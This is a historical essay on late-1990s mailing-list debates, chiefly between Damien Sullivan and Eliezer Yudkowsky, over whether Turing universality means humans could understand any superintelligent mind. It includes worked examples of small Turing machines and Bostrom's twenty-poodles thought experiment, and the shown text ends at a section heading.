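# Early Online Debates on Superintelligence, the Limits of Computation and the Copernican Analogy

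## The lists, the blogs and the concepts they argued with

From about 1996 to 2010, the members of a few email lists and blogs argued over superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. They disagreed about whether a human could ever understand such a mind. Some held the universality claim, that a normal human with enough time and writing material could understand anything that any mind can understand. They drew this claim from the theory of computation that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing laid down in 1936. Their opponents answered with the Copernican argument, an analogy from the history of science. Astronomers had moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe and biologists had put humans among the animals, so it would be odd if human intelligence turned out to be the highest kind possible.

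### The venues

The oldest venue was the Extropians list. The Extropians were a loose, mostly libertarian movement centred in California. They wanted to use technology to escape the limits of human life, including ageing, death and the capacity of the brain. The philosopher Max More led them. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several members, More and a friend published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 in 50 copies. The email list followed in 1991. In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, More (2001) credited Perry Metzger with starting it.

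May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians list carried more messages than even the Cypherpunks list, a busy list about cryptography and privacy. Members complained of noise, and the managers tried ratings for posters and quotas on posts, which May thought worse than the problem. He and Metzger had both left by early 1994. Statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* show 24 messages from 21 people over about a week in late May 1994. By January 1996, May was hearing that the list got less than one message a day. The list became active again that summer with a public archive, and the traceable argument about superintelligence starts there.

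Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became one of its most forceful members. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the upheaval they expected to follow the first greater-than-human intelligence. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the Extropians list as the new list's parent. The next list was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, and the founding of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to that July. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* says SL4 began "around 2001", but the timeline's exact date is the better guide. According to a former member's *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky thought that most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock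 levels" above what they already knew, and SL4 was for the most shocking material. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told newcomers that the list usually preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics.

The argument then moved to blogs. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog, and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. The older list continued as extropy-chat.

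Eight people come up repeatedly:

- Damien Sullivan posted to the Extropians list from a Caltech address in the 1990s.
- Yudkowsky had no academic post. His project was "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that would rewrite its own code to become smarter and smarter.
- Hanson taught at George Mason University and tended to bring economic models to questions that others settled by analogy.
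- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, later wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Hal Finney was a programmer who took part in the early development of PGP, a program for encrypting email, as CryptoCoinsNews recounts.
- Michael Nielsen is a physicist and co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing.
- Lee Corbin was a long-standing contributor to the lists.
- Greg Egan is an Australian science-fiction novelist, many of whose characters are minds running as software.

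### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

Two older texts supplied much of the vocabulary. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. This would produce an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

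That argument depends largely on the definition. A machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task must also surpass them at designing machines. Good's premises leave open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take, and they are irrelevant to whether people could understand the designs.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the intelligence explosion to the idea of an unknowable future. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that once it did, people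 would have to discard their old models. He drew partly on science fiction, whose writers had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer in.

Vinge also split superhuman intelligence into a weak and a strong form, and much of the later debate depends on this distinction. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running fast. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters is then about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Strong superhumanity would be something more than speed. He illustrated it with a dog, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A believer in the universality claim can accept weak superhumanity, and even that some minds are much better than ours at coming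 up with ideas, but denies that any mind has thoughts a human could not follow with enough time. The strong Singularity is the contrary claim that superintelligent minds would be incomprehensible to humans in principle, not merely faster or better informed.

Vinge did not prove the strong version, or claim to. He wrote that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and that he had "only analogies to point to" about the aftermath. The dog example makes a fair case that speed would not make up for a dog's lack of ability, but it does not settle whether humans stand to some other mind as dogs stand to humans, or whether people have passed a threshold that dogs have not. Vinge was also not certain that the Singularity would happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had put computers ten to forty years away from the raw power of the brain, but a minority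 thought the gap might be as wide as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge allowed that if the minority was right, there might never be a Singularity.

The Extropians discussed Vinge's idea of a singularity for two weeks in September 1998, and Hanson put a selection of the posts online as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). The first is Finney's message, with the subject line "Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?"

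### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing imagined a device, now called a Turing machine, to describe exactly what such a person does when following fixed rules. It has a long tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. *Turing Machines*, De Mol's (2018) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a machine with only two states. Here the states are called A and B, and the tape begins with a 0 in every square.

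| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | write 0, move right, go to B | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to A | write 1, move right, go to A |

The machine starts in A, writes 0, moves right and enters B. There it reads another 0, replaces it with 1, moves right and returns to A. It repeats these steps endlessly, filling the tape with 010101 and so on. Since the head always moves to a new square, it never reads a 1, and the machine never uses the last column.

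That machine does one job, but Turing also described a single machine that can do the job of any other. Suppose someone writes the table above on a tape as a string of symbols, and beside it a copy of the little machine's own tape, with a mark for the head's position and a note of the current state. A universal Turing machine reads the state and the marked symbol, searches the string for the matching rule, makes the change, moves the mark, updates the note, and repeats. With a different table in place of the string, the same machine does a different job, which is also how one laptop can run both a chess program and a payroll. Computer scientists call it emulation when one system reproduces another's behaviour by carrying out its steps. The universality claim starts from the fact that a patient person with a pencil can do everything the universal machine does, as long as the paper lasts.

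The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every method that mathematicians call effective. Jack Copeland sets out four conditions for an effective method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it must give its result in a finite number of steps. A human being must be able, at least in principle, to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and must need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so.

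A method that works in principle can take too long to carry out. The truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of simple logic is true whatever its letters stand for, is an effective method, but it needs one row for every combination of true and false. A formula with 50 letters needs about 1.1 million billion rows. A clerk who finished one row every second would need some 36 million years.

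Logicians have good reasons to accept the thesis. Church had defined calculability differently, through repeated substitution, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, changed his mind after he saw Turing's analysis. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis ultimately rested on intuition. The converse, that a person can carry out any Turing machine's program by rote, is easy to show, because the program is a list of instructions that require no ingenuity.

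Turing's results do not establish the limits of what minds or physical objects can do. In the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that was online in 2000, while the lists were arguing, Copeland wrote that it was a common error to think these results entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, or indeed any physical system. He quoted examples from well-known philosophers, including John Searle and the Churchlands. The logician Robin Gandy had separated the two ideas in 1980. His "Thesis M" is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate. It is false if one allows purely notional machines, such as one that performs each step in half the time of the step before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Nobody knows whether it is true of machines that obey the actual laws of physics.

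The version of the Church-Turing thesis that matters most for minds goes back to the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram in 1985. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Copeland describes it as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, and he treats it as an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to uncomputable behaviour, but nobody has shown that such conditions can occur in nature.

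So anyone who reasons from the Church-Turing thesis to the powers of the human brain also needs a physical premise. The gap is narrower for the kind of mind that people on the lists mostly discussed. If a superintelligence is a program on an ordinary digital computer, a universal Turing machine can by definition run it, and so can a clerk, very slowly. The last of Copeland's conditions raises a harder problem. The clerk needs no insight to follow the instructions, so the thesis alone does not settle whether following them would give the clerk any.

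### The surviving record

The public archive of the Extropians list begins in July 1996. Before that, only paying members could join, and they could not copy postings to anyone else, as Harvey Newstrom recalled in a message to which Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Nextropians*. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, disliked the secrecy and passed on the address of a new web archive that David McFadzean had announced on 25 July. He granted in the same message, which More (1996) answered in *Re: History/archive of list*, that the old rule had let people speak with some confidence that their employers would not find out. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, confirmed that the first five years had no archive and suggested that members repost their best old messages. When Yudkowsky learned of the gap three years later, he compared it, in capitals, to the burning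 of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because he had kept practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others had too.

The site hosting the public posts blocked search engines, so Wei Dai, a programmer and former member, made a mirror that they could index. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a newer tool, makes the posts much easier to read. It began with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and its maker later added extropy-chat, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Readers can follow a thread or a single author, filter by topic, and look up forgotten jargon in a glossary. According to a commenter there, extropy-chat's archive starts about a year and a half after Dai's mirror stops, so researchers who use only those two sources will miss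 the period in between.

The messages are very good evidence of who argued what, and when. They carry names and dates, and members usually quoted the lines they were answering, so a reader can check whether somebody held a view or an opponent merely attributed it to them. But the dates are not always reliable, and one folder of 1,633 messages, *Extropians By Subject*, runs from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because somebody's computer clock was wrong. Names can mislead too. Sullivan (1996), in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human*, posted as "Twirlip of Greymist", which echoes a character in one of Vinge's novels, and put his real name only at the foot of the message. Some discussion may also have happened in private, since More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announced a second list for Extropy Institute members only.

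The archive is much weaker evidence of how common a view was. Stross (2000), in *Re: META: 328 subscribers*, contributed to a March 2000 thread whose subject line puts the readership at 328, but people who only read left no record of their views. *Message counts, contributor counts and subscriber counts*, which covers a family of academic lists in San Diego, has the same limitation, since some subscribers presumably never posted. Those who did post were not a representative sample of any wider group. When someone asked in 1998 how many transhumanists there were in the world, Kathryn Aegis pointed out that any figure would depend on self-identification within a self-selected group, in a message quoted by Prengel (1998) in *Re: Re: Number of transhumanists*. Counting posts on each side would not help much either, because one stubborn member can write as many posts as twenty others.

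## The argument that universal computation makes every mind understandable

Damien Sullivan, writing as Twirlip of Greymist, presented the universality claim to the Extropians on 29 November 1996. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who expected superintelligences to be beyond human understanding. Both men called such beings "Powers", after the godlike minds in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *PHIL*, Sullivan (1996) accepted that incomprehensible Powers were possible, but said he had seen nothing that made believing in them more than religious faith.

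### Sullivan's opening message

Sullivan's argument starts with the physical universe, which people after Newton thought of as a clock and later as a computer. He called the computer a more complicated clock, and compared the chance added by quantum mechanics to dice inside the clock. He also said that many people seem able to act as universal Turing machines. If both things are true, he argued, it is hard to see how the universe could produce a problem that people could not comprehend. He made one exception, the question of why anything exists.

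Powers might think faster than people, and some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, but Sullivan counted these as differences of degree, like those between a Pentium and the much older 8086 processor, or between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, which does one job and cannot take a new program. He saw no reason to think that anything stands above humans as a computer stands above a wristwatch. His "very vague thesis" was therefore that all undamaged human beings and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility". He added as a corollary that he might never know if he was wrong, since someone who met a thought beyond all human understanding would presumably have trouble telling it from nonsense.

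Sullivan illustrated the thesis with a picture he remembered from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. A square stands for all truths, and a branching tree inside it stands for the truths that a mechanical procedure can list. If the tree is human knowledge, a newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly grow several new layers, but it would still be inside the square. The picture gives his thesis little support, because whatever any mind knows is a truth and so lies inside the square by definition. It doesn't show whether a human could follow the new branches. Sullivan wrote only that they "could well be" comprehensible to a broad-minded person with enough time and the desire to learn.

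He granted that some ideas might be too big for a human mind, yet concluded that a human, given time and data, could understand anything a Power could do. Both can be true only if notes on paper count as part of a person's memory. Someone could then understand an idea while only ever holding a small piece of it in mind.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had a "totally irrefutable answer" but that it was too early to give it. In the meantime, he offered some answers that could be refuted. One involved a person who has lost both sight and the visual cortex, and who can no longer picture a flat surface or remember what seeing was like. Yudkowsky thought this person could comprehend a picture by Escher, the artist known for his impossible buildings, "but only intellectually", as a puzzle about which parts are consistent with which. Likewise, a human with unlimited memory might need billions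 of lifetimes to reach a "distant causal comprehension" of something that a Power invented offhand. This conceded a good deal to Sullivan, since a distant comprehension is still a comprehension of some sort.

On 1 December Sullivan questioned the popular comparison with a human from a few thousand years ago who could not understand modern society. He agreed that many adults from that time would be terribly confused, but said a child from then, raised today, would grow up no differently from a modern one. He asked whether the Singularity was supposed to be incomprehensible even to a human raised in it. In two of Vinge's stories set after it, the human characters seem more or less unenhanced, and only their tools make no sense. Sullivan's question is a good one because the ancient visitor's confusion is evidence only that people find unfamiliar things confusing, not that there is a permanent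 limit on what they can learn.

### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

Yudkowsky's belief in such a limit came partly from personal experience. In a thread titled "Singularity-worship", he wrote that years after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he was still finding things in it that he had missed. He knew he would never match Hofstadter, and he thought that some of his own mental faculties were "crippled". He concluded that the work of someone smarter than oneself is almost impossible to comprehend, even if that person is an ordinary mortal. He said that when he tried to picture the Powers, he was magnifying the gap he had felt between one human mind and a better one.

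Sullivan took his answer from the same book. Hofstadter describes two simple programming languages, BlooP ("bounded loop") and FlooP ("free loop"). A BlooP program must set the maximum number of repetitions before each loop begins, so it always stops eventually. FlooP drops this rule, so a FlooP program can run forever, for example by counting up from 1 until it reaches a negative number. But dropping the rule also lets FlooP programs compute functions that no BlooP program can, such as the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function BlooP can compute.

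FlooP can express everything a Turing machine can compute. GlooP would be a third language, more powerful than FlooP in the way that FlooP is more powerful than BlooP. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, GlooP does not exist, because FlooP can already express every step-by-step mechanical method.

Sullivan cast Yudkowsky as BlooP, correctly seeing that FlooP is much greater and extrapolating to a GlooP that is greater still. Sullivan's objection was that the series may end at FlooP. Yudkowsky drew a line from damaged minds up through healthy ones and assumed it would keep rising, but Sullivan said it "could plateau at some universal point". If at least some humans are equivalent to FlooP, Powers would be vastly better than humans at inventing things and would find far more things obvious, but they would only equal humans in what they could comprehend.

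This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's inference. It gives a real case in which a large step up is also the last one, so meeting a smarter person is poor evidence that the steps continue. But it does not establish that human comprehension is another such case. Mathematicians can prove that BlooP and FlooP differ in which functions their programs can compute, but neither man had a comparable measure of what a mind can comprehend. Sullivan seems to have known this. He wrote that he was not sure he was right, that something like GlooP might exist after all, and that he did not yet know enough mathematics to appreciate a proof if there was one.

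### Smartness and the Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky gave his main reply on the evening of 3 December. It opens with a definition of smartness from his web essay "Staring into the Singularity". The definition depends on what he called semantic primitives, the units a mind takes in as simple wholes. His examples, in a message the next day, were visual images, motor skills and links between cause and effect. He distinguished four things:

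| A measure of smartness | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| What is obvious | How the mind manipulates its primitives |
| What is obvious in retrospect | Which primitives the mind has |
| What the mind can comprehend | How its primitives can fit together into larger structures |
| What the mind can invent | How it can manipulate those structures |

Sullivan compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in computational complexity theory. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in. Sullivan used these terms, for which he had already thanked Yudkowsky, to say that future minds might invent things that humans could not invent in any practical time but could still understand.

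One list member complained that Yudkowsky was offering a "measure" without any way of measuring. In reply, Yudkowsky suggested using the SAT, the American college entrance test, to measure the ability to trace single causal links, though he did not know why it worked. He added that Rubik's Cube could probably test the handling of visual primitives. Neither test would measure the limits of what a person can comprehend, which was the question in dispute.

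The second idea in the reply was the "Perceptual Transcend", which happens when the structures of one generation of minds become the primitives of the next. Whatever the old minds could comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever they could invent becomes obvious. Learning to read is a small human example. A child puts together the letters of a word, while an adult just sees the word. After one full Perceptual Transcend, a mind would take in all human knowledge in "a single flash of experience", the way people now take in a picture.

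Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, which would automatically turn the old structures into primitives. He left open whether anyone could invent a qualitatively new layer of structures on top. If not, a designer could build the old kinds of structure from the new primitives, and he expected the resulting Power to evolve better ones. His worst case was a machine that perceived all human knowledge by brute force and automated all progress without conscious creativity. He admitted he had thought up the Perceptual Transcend in about thirty seconds, and he had faith, which he called "unjustified but probable", that the Powers would find something better.

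He concluded that the Powers would have primitives that human brains could not comprehend and "could only simulate through billions of years of labor". He therefore called Turing-equivalence "practically irrelevant", even though it means that a person and a Power can in principle carry out the same computations.

This argument works well for speed and scale, since a mind that sees at a glance what a person needs a career to learn would soon outpace people. It does not establish the strong Singularity, because each new primitive is by construction an old structure that humans could already comprehend. A patient human could in principle unpack the Power's ideas into familiar ones, even if a single idea took a library of books to explain. Yudkowsky needed the qualitatively new layer to get ideas that no amount of unpacking would explain, and he had left open whether such a layer was possible.

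### What each side conceded

Sullivan replied on 9 December: "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He had taken the strong Singularity to mean Powers working on a level that humans "utterly cannot comprehend", and Yudkowsky was now saying that humans could simulate them, given long enough. Sullivan contrasted this with a dog, which would not achieve human-level thought even given a billion years. Many Turing machines can never emulate a universal one, such as the two-state machine that writes 010101 forever. Sullivan therefore accepted what Vinge had said about dogs but denied that it applied to humans, who in his view had already reached universality.

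Sullivan also conceded that Turing-equivalence might well be irrelevant in practice between a human and a brain 1,000 kilometres across, though he insisted that it was still relevant in theory. He was challenging only the "super-strong Singularity", and had already described a milder one that he would accept. In that scenario, somebody turns the Earth into grey goo (a mass of tiny machines), organises the goo into a new brain for himself, and uses it to solve one hand of FreeCell, a card game. Sullivan would call this a Singularity even though humans could comprehend the scenario and had evidently just invented it.

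The two men therefore largely agreed on practical matters. Both expected minds that would invent far more than humans could, and both accepted that a human would need an absurdly long time to follow such a mind step by step. They still disagreed about what the human would gain by doing so. Sullivan gave two different answers without acknowledging the difference. He wrote that he was contending that humans can simulate the Powers at all, and two sentences later that humans could understand what the Powers invented.

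Sullivan also applied a time limit to inventing but not to understanding. He argued that Powers would be better at inventing because humans could not do it "in practical time", but that humans would be equal in understanding because they could manage it in theory. With unlimited time, a human could also invent whatever a Power could, for instance by writing out every possible text in order of length, although recognising the good ones would be a separate problem. Sullivan partly saw this, adding in brackets that humans could invent the same things but "it would take even longer". Applying a practical time limit to both abilities puts his claim of equal understanding in doubt, while removing the limit from both also removes the Powers' advantage in invention.

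### Sullivan's restatement of 1998

The argument came up again in July 1998, after Sullivan complained that there was something incoherent about a "magical" superintelligence produced through AI. He said its believers used the Church–Turing thesis to argue that AI was possible, then assumed that the result would do something beyond Turing-completeness, the power to compute whatever a Turing machine can. Eugene Leitl, another member, asked him to explain, and Hanson posted a link to an essay of Sullivan's. Nielsen quoted the essay's conclusion, the same "very vague thesis" as in 1996, and objected that different kinds of computer may need very different physical resources for the same job. Sullivan said he had forgotten about the essay but was not ashamed of it after two years. He summed up his argument as "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer."

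Sullivan included the first half of that sentence for his opponents. Most people who expected superintelligent AI thought that human intelligence was a kind of computation, so they expected a computer to be capable of it. Sullivan wanted to hold them to this view. If thinking is computation, a superintelligence is another computation, and a person can carry out its steps with pencil and paper. Strictly, the second half does not depend on the first, because a person can work through a computer's program by hand whether or not any computer could emulate a person. The symmetry makes people and computers equal only in what they can carry out, although it sounds like a broader equality.

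Sullivan imagined superintelligences as bigger and faster than humans but understandable, "both in principle and (eventually) in detail", though the detailed understanding might be out of date by the time humans reached it. He compared the human to an 8086 chip trying to crack encryption keys that a much later chip generates and changes every day. Leitl asked whether it was presumptuous to think that nothing could surpass a "bipedal ape". Sullivan replied that it was no more presumptuous than assuming there is no GlooP.

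Sullivan also distinguished understanding from prediction. People in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, but nobody thinks this made 1898 incomprehensible. He read Vinge as worrying that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Sullivan thought they could imagine plenty, and that whatever happened could very likely be explained to them. He wrote that a human acting as a universal Turing machine could compute anything "unless we run out of memory," but admitted that he had forgotten what the proofs in this area state and did not know whether he could prove the opposing view inconsistent.

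### The step from carrying out to understanding

Put together from his messages of 1996 and 1998, Sullivan's argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI would be a program running on a digital computer.
2. A universal Turing machine can run any such program.
3. A person with enough time and paper can do whatever a universal Turing machine does.
4. So a person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking.
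5. Anyone who can carry out every step of a process can come to understand it.
6. So a person could understand anything that a superintelligence thinks.

Yudkowsky had told the list that one flaw destroys an argument whose steps all depend on each other. The first step here is an assumption about how people will build the AI, and it was reasonable for the AI that the lists mostly discussed. The second follows from Turing's construction of the universal machine. The third is true because following a program takes no ingenuity. The fourth follows from the first three, and the fifth is the weak step.

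The Church–Turing thesis supports less of this argument than Sullivan suggested. It gives good reason to think that no future programming technique will turn out to be GlooP. A program that improves itself a million times will still compute only what a Turing machine can, and anyone who expects it to do more needs to explain how. This does constrain claims about magical superintelligence. But the thesis does not cover limits on time or paper, or the physics of the brain. It also does not support the fifth step, because a clerk can follow an effective method without insight.

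A child can correctly multiply 13 by 12 using the following method without any idea why it works. The child writes the two numbers side by side, then repeatedly halves the left one, ignoring remainders, and doubles the right one until the left one reaches 1. This gives the pairs 13 and 12, 6 and 24, 3 and 48, and 1 and 96. The child then crosses out any pair whose left number is even, here 6 and 24, and adds the remaining right-hand numbers, 12, 48 and 96, to get 156. The method works because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, and the remaining numbers are one, four and eight times 12. Someone who knows this can predict the result of changing a step, or spot a mistake without redoing the sum.

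The best support for the fifth step is that most people can close this particular gap in a few minutes. Sullivan had in mind a broad-minded person who wants to learn and can stop, look back and make notes, not a clerk who follows rules without curiosity. In December 1996 he was leaning towards an idea of "Universal Self-Aware Turing Machines", perhaps because he felt that universality alone was not enough, but he did not explain there what self-awareness would add. To repair the argument, he would need to show that a person who can inspect every step of a process will always eventually find an account of it that a human can hold in mind. Turing's results do not bear on that claim, which is about human psychology.

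In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) attacked the fifth step and called Sullivan's position mathematically "flat wrong". He described a computation whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) states can produce. Such outputs must exist because there are only finitely many smaller machines, and each produces at most one output from a blank tape. A person with unlimited time and storage could simulate the quintillion-state machine. But the brain has only about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so Yudkowsky argued that it was incapable of representing the machine's behaviour as a whole, "much less noticing, understanding, or inventing" its properties.

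"Flat wrong" is too strong. The example shows that some things are too big to fit in a human head, which Sullivan had already accepted in his first message. It refutes the universality claim only if understanding something means holding all of it in the head at once, and the two men disagreed about whether it does. Yudkowsky also questioned whether the real Singularity would involve information on that scale.

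Yudkowsky had a better argument that did not depend on size. He wrote that a sufficiently smart mind could write short programs that humans could read but not understand. If too many properties interact on too many levels, a person might be unable to form the abstract model that makes sense of them, even if the model has only a few dozen parts. Writing the parts down would not obviously help, because the person could still fail to see how they fit together. Yudkowsky gave no example of such a program and no measurement of the human limit, so this was a hypothesis. But it is the right kind of hypothesis, because it is about understanding and the universality of Turing machines does not rule it out.

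Yudkowsky also remarked that someone might train a dog to push the tokens of a Turing machine around without understanding them. This is a stronger objection to Sullivan's position than the quintillion states. Sullivan's threshold was the ability to act as a universal machine, and he had put humans above it and dogs below it. If a trained dog can also act as one, given enough tokens and patience, that ability does not distinguish human understanding from a dog's. Yudkowsky added that if he simulated all of a reader's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse the reader's high-level thoughts. The philosopher John Searle had made the same point famous with his Chinese room, in which a man who does not understand Chinese answers questions in it by following rules.

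Sullivan and Yudkowsky were often defending different claims. Sullivan's is most plausible for a Power's results, such as a proof or a design, which the Power or someone else could explain in stages, while Yudkowsky's is most plausible for the inner workings of the mind that produced them. By 1998 Yudkowsky was limiting his conclusion in this way, holding that the Singularity would be incomprehensible "in the internal processes if not necessarily the external goals". He thought he might even bet that the behaviour humans could observe from outside would follow a few simple rules that anyone could understand.

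## Thought experiments on emulation and understanding

In 1998, Yudkowsky argued against Sullivan using the example of a dog that pushes a Turing machine's tokens. The example had already appeared on the Extropians list. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence just by running fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would too.

### Twenty poodles

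Like Sullivan, Bostrom started from the fact that a patient person with enough paper can act as a universal Turing machine. He took Church's thesis to mean that a Turing machine can compute anything a mechanism can, including a brain or any finite superintelligence. He concluded that a speeded-up person who followed the right program could be a superintelligence, and guessed that the program might even be short enough to memorise. Church's thesis does not cover every mechanism without an extra premise about physics. Bostrom partly supplied this premise by assuming that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose was wrong to argue that the brain does something no computer can.

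Bostrom's thought experiment uses twenty poodles. A trainer spends a few months teaching them the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Somebody then copies their brains into a planet-sized computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a virtual tape and follow the simple instructions written along one side of it. There are twenty dogs because a bored dog makes mistakes, but twenty will not all get bored at once. The majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If each dog independently made a mistake one time in ten, a majority would be wrong together less than once in a million steps. The program on the tape is either a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius, so the system as a whole performs feats of genius.

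Three members made much the same objection within hours. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he was "entirely incorrect", because "It isn't the human that's superintelligent, it's the program", no matter who or what carries out the operations. Finney said that fast humans or dogs could create a superintelligence in this way but would not be one. He also complained that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, since anyone who had the program could run it much better on a computer. Anders Sandberg distinguished the quality of a mind's solutions from the number of problems it solves in a given time. He argued that speed increases only the number, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for thousands of years.

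Bostrom agreed the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent. This concession is a problem for the universality claim, because if the dogs gain no understanding by running the program, a human gains none merely by running it.

Finney preferred to ask whether a person who thought a million times faster, using only his own reasoning, would be a superintelligence. In June 1996 he had argued on the list that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long they thought. He had proposed testing this by giving an average man unlimited time to solve hard Mensa problems. Sullivan was more hopeful. He thought a dog's hardware would prevent it from ever arriving at relativity, but that a normal human, or one not very far above average, might do so.

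In reply to Finney, Bostrom imagined giving an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms to a normal person who knows the basics of programming. He hypothesized that a teacher could show this person in less than a week how to program a superintelligence, because with that much computing power a crude method, such as simulating evolution, might be enough. Bostrom soon noticed that the computer would need a formal test of intelligence, since judging every candidate by hand would take too long, and that a fixed IQ test would only produce networks that could answer those particular questions. Even if someone solved this problem, the hypothesis would show only that an ordinary person can produce a superintelligence. That person would not need to understand the result, just as a dog breeder does not need to understand genes.

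### The Chinese room

Both sides of the argument appealed to John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* (2004), a man in a room knows only English and follows English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. According to the same entry, Searle drew the narrow conclusion that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but does not produce real understanding. He also drew the broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes that computers can at best simulate.

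Yudkowsky, Finney and Corbin all rejected Searle's conclusions with what philosophers call the systems reply, the first reply listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Bostrom's speeded-up human with a memorised program is the same case. Defenders of the systems reply say that one head would then contain two minds, only one of which would know Chinese.

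The systems reply supports the idea of machine understanding but makes the universality claim harder to defend. Anyone who says the system understands Chinese but the man does not can't also say that the man comes to understand it by operating the system. Searle's supporters can't say this either, because they think nothing in the room understands Chinese.

A person could run a program perfectly without learning anything about what it does. Suppose a clerk has to sort strings of black and white beads into two boxes. He begins each string in state P, reads the beads from left to right, and changes state according to a table of rules. If he finishes in P, he puts the string in the left box. Otherwise, he puts it in the right one.

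| State | If the bead is white | If the bead is black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | stay in P | go to Q |
| Q | go to R | go to P |
| R | go to Q | stay in R |

Suppose the beads are black, white, black, white, black. The clerk goes from P to Q, then to R, stays in R, goes back to Q and finishes in P, so he puts the string in the left box. He could sort a million strings correctly without knowing what the boxes are for.

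The program tests whether a number is divisible by three. The beads are the number's binary digits, white for 0 and black for 1, and the string above represents 21. Each state stands for a remainder, 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. Each new digit doubles the number so far and adds 0 or 1, and the table gives the new remainder.

A short explanation closes the gap, as it does with the child's multiplication. Members who returned to the question in October 2002 disagreed about whether there is always an explanation that a human can understand.

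### Corbin's trillion-year mathematician

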